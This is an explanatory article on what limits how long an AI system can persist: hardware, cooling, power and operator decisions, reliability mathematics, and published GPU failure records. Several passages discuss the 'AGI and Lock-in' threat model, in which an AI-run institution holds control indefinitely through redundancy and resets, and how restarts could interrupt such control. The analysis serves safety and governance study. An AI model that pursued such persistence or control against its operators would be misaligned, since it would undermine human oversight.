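# Dependence on hardware, power and human operators as a limit on how long an AI can persist

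## What an AI needs in order to persist

An artificial intelligence (AI) system of the kind now in wide use is a trained model, which consists of a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, and the software that computes answers from them. The weights do nothing by themselves. Someone has to load them onto working chips, power and cool those chips, and keep paying for all of it. The model's operator is the company or person who controls the machines and can stop the model or use its machines for other work.

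On the other hand, an AI does not age and could move to new hardware, whereas death has limited human power structures throughout history, as Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) makes the stronger argument that, with error correction and copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could erase the values stored in such a system. Yet an AI stops when its power fails, while a human ruler can govern through a blackout. Which of the two lasts longer depends on what would end the AI's activity or influence, how likely that is, and whether anyone could undo it.

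### Four things that can last or be lost

Persistence means that an AI continues to exist and remains able to act. It has several parts, because an AI has at least four layers and any one of them can be lost while the others remain.

An instance is one running copy of a model. Operators usually run many at once. An instance ends whenever its process stops, whether because of a fault or a routine restart.

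A model's weights are a file that can be stored on a disk without power, and an operator can start any number of instances from it. Whether the weights survive depends mostly on whether somebody keeps the file. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the AI company Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists.

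An AI also has information it has picked up since training. Part of this is working state, the intermediate results that a model holds in chip memory while it handles a request. For long inputs, this state can exceed 300 gigabytes, according to *GhostServe* (2026), and it is normally lost when the instance stops. The loss is often slight. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA, note in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) that a new instance can rebuild the state by rereading the same text, typically within seconds. This works only if the text still exists somewhere. The other part is accumulated memory, which consists of notes, logs and instructions kept in ordinary storage, and it outlives the instance.

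Restoring an AI's files does not guarantee that it will have the same identity. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes AI agents (models set up to carry out tasks over many steps) that resumed a session with their conversation history but without the standing instructions that had given them an identity. Some reverted to the underlying model's default identity, sometimes with no visible change in behavior.

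The fourth layer is the AI's position, meaning the access, tasks, resources and trust it has at a given time. This is comparable to the office a leader holds. The position consists largely of other people's arrangements, such as accounts, contracts and habits, so nobody can back it up.

Suppose a company uses a model to order its supplies, and the operator switches the model off for a month and then restarts it. The weights are unchanged. The old instance is gone, but a new one is running within minutes of the restart. The saved notes are intact but describe last month's stock. The model can still do the job, but the company has given purchasing to another model, and the old passwords have expired.

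Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a milder version of this. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Fable 5 returned with a stricter automatic filter that also blocked harmless coding requests more often. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, now answers the requests that the filter blocks.

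Philosophers disagree about which layer, if any, is "the AI". David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the thing a user talks to belongs to a conversation's thread of memory, and is neither the abstract model nor the hardware. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) surveys rival candidates, including the model, the persona and the instance, and defends another, a "functional self" that separate systems could share. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) raises the possibility that people can recognize an AI's character without resolving this dispute. The dispute matters a good deal for whether an AI can die, but a discussion of how long an AI can go on acting only needs to specify which layer survived in each case.

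### The chain of dependence

An instance runs only while a whole chain of other things is in order. The links fail at very different speeds.

An AI depends first on its chips. Most large models run on chips called GPUs, and the largest do not fit in the memory of one, so operators split each copy across several, sometimes dozens. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that these GPUs work so closely together that losing any one immediately disables the whole copy and loses its working state. Other copies take over the interrupted requests. In the paper's simulations of the standard recovery method, those requests waited 24 to 29 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with about one second normally. The failed copy needs some minutes to reload.

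A server commonly holds eight GPUs. If it crashes, loses power or reboots for maintenance, all eight stop at once, and so does every copy of the AI that runs even partly on them.

A network fault leaves the chips running but interrupts the exchange of intermediate results between servers. A copy of the model that spans several servers then stalls, and the operator's software treats it as failed once the delay passes a set limit. Training a model ties together far more machines than running one, and *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that one failed component in Meta's computing clusters can leave thousands of GPUs idle. If the building loses its outside connection, the copy keeps computing, but no one can reach it and it can't affect anything outside the building.

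A loss of cooling leaves a little more time before computing stops. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, call the worst-case interval between the two the ride-through time. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, puts it at a minute or more, and often several, for air-cooled servers. Liquid-cooled servers under full load slowed themselves down to avoid damage about 30 seconds after the liquid stopped flowing. Those measurements come from servers with much less powerful processors than today's, so the ride-through time in a current AI data center may well be shorter.

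When the grid goes down, batteries power the servers until diesel generators start. Chillers and pumps usually have no batteries, ASHRAE notes, so the servers produce heat that nothing removes until the generators start. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes a simulation in which a site without battery-backed pumps or stored cold water exceeded its temperature limits within seconds. For a liquid-cooled design, a tank of chilled water was enough to prevent this. If a building has neither batteries nor generators, every AI instance in it stops as soon as the grid fails. Batteries and generators together can keep the instances running until the fuel runs out, which depends partly on whether roads are open for deliveries. Fortune (2026) reported that floods in Texas in 2025 forced data centers onto their diesel generators and cut off repair crews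 at the same time.

If the technicians stopped coming to work, an AI's servers would drop out gradually rather than all at once. Automatic checks on Meta's clusters take a faulty server out of service until it passes them again. Some faults clear by themselves or with a reset, while others need a new part from the manufacturer. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days. If every failure needed a repair and none got one, half the servers would be out of use after about 107 days. The true decline would be slower, since many faults are temporary. Meanwhile, the operator could keep moving instances of the AI onto working servers until too few remained to hold even one copy. A shortage of spare parts would also reduce the number of working servers gradually.

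An AI also needs its operator to keep running it. Even when all the hardware works, the operator can stop a model as fast as someone can enter a command. Standing rules can also stop a job. On Meta's research clusters, a more urgent job can displace a running one after two hours, and no job may run for more than seven days. Commercial services do not use those limits, but they do retire models. Anthropic says it does so because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired that model on January 5, 2026, though the company's promise to keep weights covers it. Spare machines do not protect a model from such a decision, because the same operator controls them.

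### The vocabulary of failure

Reliability engineers measure such failures in terms that carry over to people surprisingly well. The central one is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still working fails, or that a leader still in office loses it. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, lists "force of mortality" as another name for it. Formally it is a limit. Take the probability that an item fails in the short interval after time t, given that it has survived to t, divide by the length of the interval, and let the interval shrink to zero. In symbols,

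λ(t) = f(t) / R(t),

where R(t) is the probability of surviving to time t and f(t) is the probability density of failing at t.

Saereesitthipitak and colleagues at NVIDIA counted 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on a cluster with about 150 running copies of various models, a hazard rate of about 0.3 per copy per day. Most of these were software failures on chips that stayed healthy, so this is not the rate at which hardware breaks. The mean time to failure is the average time a component or system works before it fails. When the hazard rate is constant, it is the inverse of that rate, here about 3.3 days.

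Availability is the share of time a system is working, calculated as mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the time to recover. The median recovery on the NVIDIA cluster took 3.5 minutes, so the same copy fails about twice a week but is available about 99.9% of the time. Quoting only one of these figures can make an AI seem frailer or more permanent than it is.

Something does not age if its hazard rate does not rise with time, though the rate can still be high from the first day.

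A checkpoint is a saved copy of a computation's state from which it can resume after a failure. Kokolis and colleagues found that large jobs at Meta typically saved one every hour, so a failure at a random moment erased half an hour of work on average.

Redundancy means keeping more copies or parts than a system needs, so that losing one does not stop it. If a model's weights are stored in three cities, and each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million, provided the losses are independent.

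The earlier figure assumes that the copies fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one event or decision disables several copies at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines such events as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". If there is also a yearly chance of one in a thousand that the owner orders the deletion of every copy in the three cities, the risk of total loss rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and a fourth copy would hardly change it.

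### What to compare with a human leader

A human leader also has layers: a body, an office and a following. One can be lost while another remains, much as with an AI. A leader in good health can lose office, for example through an election or a coup, and a movement can continue after its founder dies or abandon a founder who is still alive.

Comparing the wrong layer of an AI with a human leader can support almost any conclusion about how long an AI lasts. An AI looks very fragile if an instance's three-day run is compared with a monarch's reign, and nearly immortal if a weights file that could last decades on a disk is compared with a president's term. An instance that stops and restarts within minutes has undergone something closer to sleep than to death. The nearest equivalent to a leader's death is the loss of every copy of the weights, though the match is loose because a person has only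 one body. An AI's loss of position is comparable to a leader's loss of office, and the users and staff who rely on an AI are the closest thing it has to followers.

Whether a loss is final also depends on the layer. A retired model, like a deposed leader but unlike a dead one, can return as long as its weights exist and someone is willing to run them. Replacement is harder to classify. If an operator gives a model's tasks to its next version, the role stays in the same model family, but the new version may have different goals, which makes this more like a succession than a long reign.

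## Theory: what copying and repair can achieve

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that an AI could persist almost indefinitely. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They ask whether an institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and much of their answer is ordinary computer engineering.

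An authoritarian regime may change direction whenever its leader dies and another takes over. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. However, an estimate by Anders Sandberg suggests that dictators would not rule much longer if they did not age. Aging would not force a succession on an AI, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins.

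Chips and disks occasionally get a digit wrong, so stored data can slowly degrade. But today's AI systems use discrete numbers, so a machine can restore a damaged digit exactly by comparing several copies and going with the majority. If each copy of a digit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million. The chance of error falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. For long files, error-correcting codes give the same kind of protection using less storage, only a small constant multiple of the original size.

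An error-correcting code can't help if an earthquake destroys the whole building. But such events are rare and easy to notice, so an institution can keep copies in many regions and replace any it loses. The remaining threats are worldwide catastrophes and deliberate acts. The paper treats natural catastrophes as a minor threat. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that one causes human extinction or permanent collapse this century at about one in 10,000. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions endanger people mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants, and an AI civilization could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. If this is right, nearly all of the remaining danger comes from deliberate acts by people or other AIs.

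### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A running AI is harder to protect from errors than a stored file. It performs enormous numbers of operations, each using the results of earlier ones, so a single mistake can spread. In the classic treatment of this problem, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann assumed that every component has a small probability ε of giving the wrong output each time it acts, independently of everything else.

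His simplest example is a memory that holds one digit by copying it over and over. Let ρₛ be the probability that the digit is still right after s cycles. Then

ρₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ (ρ₀ − ½).

With ε at 0.5%, a digit that starts out correct has only a 50.3% chance of being correct after 500 cycles. The memory still outputs a digit, but that digit carries almost no information about the original.

Voting prevents this. Suppose the machine performs each step three times and a further component passes on the majority result. If each of the three results is wrong with probability η, and the voting component itself errs with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

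ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If each component has an error probability ε of 1%, repeated voting holds the signal's error probability at about 1.03%, however many rounds follow. Once ε reaches one in six, voting adds errors faster than it removes them, and every signal decays until it is no more reliable than a coin toss.

Tripling everything is impractical, because each additional step in a chain of operations triples the number of components again. Von Neumann calculated that a chain of 160 steps, which is not long, would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components. His better method carries each signal on a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as yes if at least 93% of the wires are on, and as no if at most 7% are on. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and takes votes among small groups of them, which pushes the bundle back toward all on or all off. The bundle then fails only if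 many wires go wrong together, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the size of the bundle. With ε at 0.5%, he put the probability of failure per operation at 2.7% for a bundle of 1,000 wires, 0.26% for 2,000 and 0.025% for 3,000.

Each extra thousand wires in a bundle makes a failure roughly ten times less likely. To perform ten times as many operations with the same overall chance of a mistake, a machine needs each operation to be ten times more reliable, so it needs about a thousand more wires per bundle. For a hundred times as many operations, it needs about two thousand more. The bundle size therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, and a computation of w operations takes a total number of operations proportional to w log(w) once it includes error correction.

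*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* attributes the later, rigorous proof of the bound to Dobrushin and Ortyukov. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) improves on the bound for almost all logical functions, showing that they need only a constant factor more gates.

In 1952, von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 times as much wiring to run for eight hours between errors. This was impractical, although adding another 25% would have made the computer about 1,600 times more reliable. Modern chips make so few errors that designers seldom need this kind of redundancy to correct computation, as *AGI and Lock-in* points out. Small random errors are therefore not a serious limit on how long an AI can last.

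The result assumes that a component can err at one moment and be as good as new the next, so it does not cover permanent failures. Von Neumann himself called a constant, independent error rate "an unrealistic assumption". Correction also has to continue for as long as the machine runs, because any information a computation stores, even temporarily, decays and "must be actively maintained" (Gacs and Reif, 1988). For whole servers and buildings, that maintenance means repair.

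### Two sites, step by step

A hypothetical AI runs in two data centers, either of which is enough to keep it running. Each breaks down at a constant rate λ of 0.1 a year, or once in ten years on average. This rate and the ones that follow are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. How long does it take, on average, before both sites are down at once?

Without repair, the first failure comes after 1/(2λ), or five years on average, because either of the two sites can fail. The surviving site then lasts another 1/λ, or ten years on average, for a total of 3/(2λ), or 15 years. *Reliability Calculation of a Parallel Redundant System with Different Failure Rate* (Li, 2016) derives this formula and the one for repair. A single site would last ten years on average, so doubling the hardware adds only five.

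Now let a crew repair a failed site in a week on average, a repair rate μ of 52 a year. The AI stops only if the second site fails before the crew has finished with the first. The chance of that is λ/(λ + μ), about one in 521. A first failure still comes about every five years, but the pair now gets through some 521 of them, on average, before one turns into a complete outage. The exact mean is

(3λ + μ)/(2λ²) = 52.3/0.02 ≈ 2,600 years.

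The second site is valuable because it keeps the AI running while someone fixes the first. The formula assumes a particular distribution of repair times, but *Reliability Considerations for a Two Element Redundant System with Generalized Repair Times* compares several distributions and finds that the result depends mainly on the failure rate multiplied by the average repair time.

A common cause, such as a faulty software update that both sites install, could also end the AI's activity. Suppose this happens at a rate of 0.01 a year, or once a century on average. When independent causes each act at a constant rate, their rates add up. The repaired pair fails by itself at about 0.0004 a year, so the total rate is about 0.0104 a year and the mean time to failure falls to 96 years. This removes more than nine-tenths of the benefit of repair.

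Finally, suppose the operator decides to switch both sites off at a rate of 0.5 a year, or once in two years on average. The total rate is then about 0.51, and the mean survival time is just under two years. Hardware that never failed would add about half a day.

An obvious response is to build a third site. The table shows its effect at each step if every failed site has its own repair crew.

| What can happen | Mean time until no site is running: two sites | Three sites |
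|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, no repair | 15 years | 18 years |
| Independent failures, repair in a week | 2,600 years | 900,000 years |
| The same, plus a common cause at 0.01 a year | 96 years | 100 years |
| The same, plus a switch-off decision at 0.5 a year | 2 years | 2 years |

Claims that copying makes software practically immortal rely on the second row. Adding a site in that row raises the mean enormously, and a fourth and fifth site would each raise it by even more. In the third row, no number of sites can raise the mean above 100 years.

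The calculation stops the first time no instance is running. In all four rows, the weights could still survive on a disk, so the AI could be run again.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes it only for small hardware errors, and relies on distance to keep larger errors from affecting several copies. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, cites a six-month log of every fault in a collection of 368 disk drives at the University of California, Berkeley, which showed significant correlations between faults. One power outage accounted for 22% of all machine restarts. The paper also lists causes that can affect copies at any distance from each other. An administrator with authority over every copy can damage all of them with one mistake, and if the owner of an encrypted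 file loses the only key, every copy becomes useless.

Baker and colleagues conclude from their model of storage failures that adding copies helps little unless the copies are also made more independent. They recommend putting copies under different administrators and organizations, and on different kinds of hardware and software. An AI company that wants to keep its weights secret can't easily store copies with other organizations.

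Even a failure that starts at one site can stop the whole system. Li gives the example of two cooling fans. If one fails and the system detects and isolates the fault, the other takes over, but an undetected fault stops the whole system. Suppose that one site failure in a hundred stops everything, perhaps because the software that should redirect users to the other site does not work. That alone cuts the 2,600 years to about 420.

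The formula also holds only if someone comes to do the repair. When the attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed a data center in New York, its work moved as planned to a backup site across a river, which had separate hardware but relied on the same staff. Baker and colleagues report that chaos in the streets kept the staff from reaching the backup site, which eventually could not keep running unattended.

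A repair cannot begin until someone notices the fault, and backups often fail silently. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that disks lose individual blocks of data without warning five times as often as they fail outright. If finding and fixing a failed site took a year on average, rather than a week, the AI's mean survival time in the example would drop from 2,600 years to 65. Waiting a year for a part would have the same effect. If repair stopped, the mean would return to 15 years.

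Over longer periods, repair means replacing the hardware. Baker and colleagues give five years as the typical lifetime of computing hardware, and old components can become impossible to buy. To last a century, an AI therefore needs an industry that keeps making compatible chips or people who move it to new ones, and either option takes money. Baker and colleagues warn that digital information is much more vulnerable than paper to an interruption in funding. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids these problems by assuming that its AIs can do every job the institution needs, including producing energy and goods, which future AIs might be able to do but present ones cannot.

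The paper's largest assumption is that there is already what it calls a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic superiority, can produce as many loyal AIs as it likes and is determined to keep control. The paper argues that intelligent opponents could not bring down such an institution, which would have the resources to watch everyone who might threaten it. In the two-site example, this amounts to assuming that the rate of switch-off decisions is close to zero. Given this assumption, the conclusion is fairly convincing, but it has little bearing on an AI whose operator can stop it with a command.

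It is also not obvious that anyone will ever hold such a position. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks advanced technology could remove aging, natural disasters and internal disorder as sources of political change, but military competition between societies is less likely to go away. He suggests it might end if one society gained an overwhelming lead or if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy. He is "far from confident" in the reasoning.

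### Decay that error correction does not reach

The economist Robin Hanson objects that complex systems decay even when all their parts are sound. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he contrasts a car, which an owner can keep running indefinitely by replacing worn parts, with software, firms, empires and legal codes, which change their own design as they adapt. Each adaptation makes the next one harder, until starting again takes less effort than continuing to patch. He adds that machine learning systems trained in one domain usually find it harder to learn a very different one. He thinks people who expect an eternal superintelligence have not considered this enough. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson writes that software is already immortal, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots".

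Error-correcting codes cannot repair old software that no longer fits its environment, because the software's bits have not changed.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputes that this is a general law. The Linux operating system began as a tool for one type of personal computer, and after decades of modification it runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Apache, a widely used web server, has a similar history. Lemire thinks such programs became more flexible with age. Hanson replies in *Why Does Software Rot?* that they lasted because their basic architecture happened to suit a problem that stayed the same, and that a program has to be rewritten from scratch when the problem requires a different architecture. He accepts one clear exception to decay, which is that generalist species have kept their ability to adapt over eons, although he suspects that this involves large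 evolutionary trade-offs.

Both men argue from examples, and neither measures how fast software decays. Lemire's examples seem enough to show that a program can outlast several generations of hardware. But Linux and Apache have lasted because programmers kept revising them, so they are also examples of software that depends on people to repair it.

*AGI and Lock-in* has no direct answer to software rot, but it discusses a related problem at length, which it calls value drift. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might gradually change its goals. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes "that arise from correct processing of data". The paper's main proposed remedy is to reset an AI to an earlier state that its supervisors have already tested, which no human institution can do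 with its members. For routine work, the institution could do this often. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order and have them compare conclusions. Where a task requires long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced one. If drift is random, a majority vote among many copies would cancel it out.

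Resets would probably work against drift, and Hanson himself forecast something similar in *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy of emulated human brains. He guessed that each emulation would become fragile after a few centuries of experience and that a copy of a fresh scan would replace it. But a reset AI has its original goals and knows nothing that has happened since it was saved, so someone has to brief it, and the briefing can influence what it decides. The more the world has changed, the longer the briefing has to be and the more opportunity there is for drift.

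The paper suggests that, as a last resort, the institution could stop the world from changing by halting technological progress and even philosophy. The paper accepts that this might be fatal in the very long run, for instance if the institution never learned to leave Earth. Only a ruler of the whole world could do this. An AI without that power can preserve its weights exactly and still lose its position to newer systems.

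Formation Research, a group that studies how harmful arrangements could become permanent, accepts the paper's claims about error correction but proposes using resets to interrupt an AI's control rather than to preserve its goals. An AI that had to restart at regular intervals would give up control each time, and others could take over during the gap. A restart can therefore preserve an AI's goals or remove it from power, depending largely on who controls the restart and what everyone else does in the meantime.

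Hanson expects the hazard rate of an AI that keeps adapting to rise with age, while according to *AGI and Lock-in*, resets could hold it level. Mathematics cannot settle this disagreement or supply the rates in the two-site example. Those rates have to come from records of failures, repairs and decisions, and they alone determine how the threats rank. With the example's invented numbers, independent hardware failure would become the main threat only if common-cause failures and switch-off decisions together occurred less than once in about 2,600 years.

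## Operating records: how often AI chips and servers fail

The two-site example used invented failure rates, but operators of large clusters have published real ones. The highest published rate is more than three thousand times the lowest, mostly because some operators count every serious error message and others count only the chips they had to replace.

### What counts as a failure

The two Meta research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied have about 24,000 GPUs between them, all of NVIDIA's A100 model. In 11 months they ran 4 million jobs. Hardware failures hit only about 0.2% of the jobs, but those jobs used nearly 19% of the computing time, because the more chips a job needs, the more likely it is that one of them fails. If each server fails at a rate r and a job needs N servers, the job's mean time to failure is

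1 / (N r).

On the larger cluster, r was 6.5 failures per thousand server-days. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs (2,048 servers) would fail every 1.8 hours on average, and a job on 131,072 GPUs about every 14 minutes. These are projections, since the team could check the formula only on jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. The formula also fits the data less closely than the paper suggests. For jobs on 1,024 GPUs, the paper reports a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours, while the formula predicts 29 hours.

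The larger cluster's 30-day average failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per thousand server-days. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links pushed the rate up in the summer of 2024. Some of the increases came from new health checks, which revealed faults that had probably been there already. The smaller cluster has the same design, but its rate was only 2.34 per thousand server-days.

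The most quoted record comes from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. About 78% of the 419 unplanned interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Unplanned interruptions occurred every three hours on average, but the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

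The claim that 9% of AI chips fail each year comes from this run. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' onboard memory. That is 220 interruptions in 54 days, or 1.34 for every hundred GPUs. A year is 6.76 times as long, so the annual rate would be 9.1 for every hundred GPUs.

The 9% counts interruptions rather than dead chips, so a GPU that crashes twice counts twice, and one that works perfectly after a reset counts as much as one that never works again. It also leaves out interruptions with other causes. Including all 419 interruptions raises the rate to about 17 a year for every hundred GPUs. The research group Epoch AI uses this broader count in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* and expresses it as one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours.

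Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about 10 a year for every hundred GPUs. Faulty GPU processors used to be the most common cause of interruptions, but they fell to fourth place after Meta fixed particular faults and began to remove malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. Counted in the same way as the 9%, this job's rate is about 3%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because some GPU faults are now classed as faults in the connection between the GPU and its server.

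A few unreliable servers can account for much of a cluster's average failure rate. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 63 servers with 504 of NVIDIA's more recent B200 GPUs. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten were GPU faults, and half of those were in the links between GPUs. Three servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators kept a server out of large jobs. Operators sometimes did this as a precaution or because a server was slow, so not all of these cases were hardware failures.

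*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) distinguishes random failures, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, from systematic ones, which recur on the same server because of a manufacturing flaw, wear or a wrong setting. It cites studies that found systematic failures to be orders of magnitude more frequent. If so, an operator can make a cluster much more reliable by permanently removing a few servers, but nobody can identify those servers in advance.

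### How many chips actually die

Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, has one of the few records of how many chips were replaced. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors. More than half were memory-access errors, which can come from a bug in a user's program or in the driver. During the study, staff replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s whose memory was failing.

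That is about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s per year, a small fraction of the usual 9%. These estimates are rough because there were so few replacements, and the H100 count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. Delta's GPUs also ran at only about half capacity on average, so chips in a busy commercial data center may fail sooner. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) uses a much larger sample, 10,693 A100s in three supercomputers, but it studies memory errors rather than replacements.

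The table puts the records on a common scale. It assumes eight GPUs per server wherever a source gives its rate by server.

| Record | What it counts | Events a year per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, A100s | Critical errors in the logs | 1,350 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | Server failures during large jobs | 30 |
| Lablup | All recorded failures | 22 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | All unexpected interruptions | 17 |
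| Lablup | GPU faults | 13 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | All unexpected interruptions | 10 |
| Data Center Dynamics, on Llama 3 | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9 |
| Cui and colleagues, H100s | Replaced GPUs | 0.8 |
| Cui and colleagues, A100s | Replaced GPUs | 0.4 |

Newer chips can be less reliable than older ones in some ways and more reliable in others. Delta's H100s had memory errors that the hardware could not correct more than three times as often as its A100s, probably mainly because each H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 40. Most other parts of the H100s were more reliable. A small control processor failed 3,857 times on the A100s and three times on the H100s, though the H100 records cover a much shorter period.

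Delta's servers were available about 99.4% of the time with A100s and 99.3% with H100s, which is an average of nine or ten minutes of downtime a day. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes one memory error that put a server out of use for 19 hours and another that took two minutes to clear. Each error put only one server out of use. GPU faults were frequent but local, so for an AI with copies on many servers, an event that stops all of them at once matters much more.

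### Why one fault stops training but hardly affects a service

During training, each GPU processes its share of the data, and then they combine their results to adjust the model's weights. On Meta's largest jobs, this cycle takes about 20 seconds. No GPU can begin the next cycle until the current one is complete, so a single failed GPU stalls all the others. In the usual setup, the whole job then has to restart from its last checkpoint.

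A service that answers users runs many independent copies of a finished model. If each copy uses 16 GPUs, the Llama 3 cluster could hold 1,024 copies. At the same failure rate, a fault would occur every three hours and stop one copy, about 0.1% of the service, until it restarted. Each copy would run for about 130 days between faults. The copies on NVIDIA's own cluster restarted every 3.3 days on average, mostly because of software, so hardware faults would add few restarts.

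Copies that use more chips are more exposed to chip failures. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with services at the Chinese company Huawei that spread one copy of a model over as many as hundreds of chips. After a chip failure, a full restart of the model DeepSeek V3 on 80 chips took 83.1 seconds. The paper's method, which removes the failed chip and rebuilds the connections among the rest, took as little as 10.2 seconds.

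When a chip fails, another chip usually holds a copy of the lost experts, or the system can reload them from disk. If neither is practical, the instance can keep running without them. In tests on DeepSeek V3, losing one in 32 experts barely reduced the model's accuracy, so an instance can survive losing a small part of its weights, at least for a time. The method handles only one failed chip at a time and does not cover a network split or the failure of several servers.

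### How often to save a training run

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work that a failure can destroy, but it takes time away from training. Let C be the time that one checkpoint costs, M the mean time between failures and t the interval between checkpoints. The share of time that goes into saving is C/t. A failure destroys t/2 of work on average, and this happens once in every M. The total share of time lost is

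C/t + t/(2M).

It is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

t = √(2CM).

Epoch AI calculates the best interval between checkpoints for the Llama 3 training run. With 2.5 seconds per checkpoint and about three hours between failures, the best interval is about four minutes, and the run loses 2.1% of its time. At the best interval, the share of time lost is √(2C/M), where C is the time per checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. A cluster with a hundred times as many GPUs, and a hundredth of the time between failures, therefore loses only ten times as large a share.

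Checkpointing becomes useless once saving takes as long as the time between failures. For a model like Llama 3, Epoch AI calculates that this would happen at around 70 million GPUs. If each GPU saved its state in the memory of other GPUs rather than on disks, the limit would rise to about 560 million. The limit is higher still for larger models, which are what anyone would train on so many chips, and Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures set no practical limit on the size of a training run. It also finds that few spare servers would be needed. A cluster of a million GPUs might lose 20 servers an hour, and people would have to replace them. If each replacement took a day, 480 spare servers would be enough, which is less than 0.4% of the total.

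The formula leaves out restart time, which has turned out to be the harder problem. At around 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes and full restarts that took up to 10 minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Failures were also nearly three times as frequent as expected from scaling up the rate on 32,000 GPUs, so the cluster's size does not fully explain them.

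They divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each of which holds a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the others continue training. The restarted group then copies the current state from neighboring groups and rejoins. This cut the delay per failure to three minutes and raised the share of useful time to 80%. Epoch AI's conclusion seems right so far, but only because engineers redesigned how the groups exchange results.

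Hardware failures during training mostly delay the next model and don't threaten models that already exist. Li and colleagues point out that a model in use needs no checkpoints, because its weights stay the same. Hardware failures would matter more for an AI that kept learning while it worked.

### Faults that nobody notices

Some defective chips produce wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. A crash delays a training run, but a silent error can corrupt the weights, and every later checkpoint may then include the damage.

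On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption and related numerical errors on seven servers caused 37 of the 678 unexpected interruptions. In one case, 32 neighboring weights in a model with 2 trillion weights jumped to enormous values. Engineers worked out which server had held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Such investigations took several hours to several days, while automatic systems handled most other faults.

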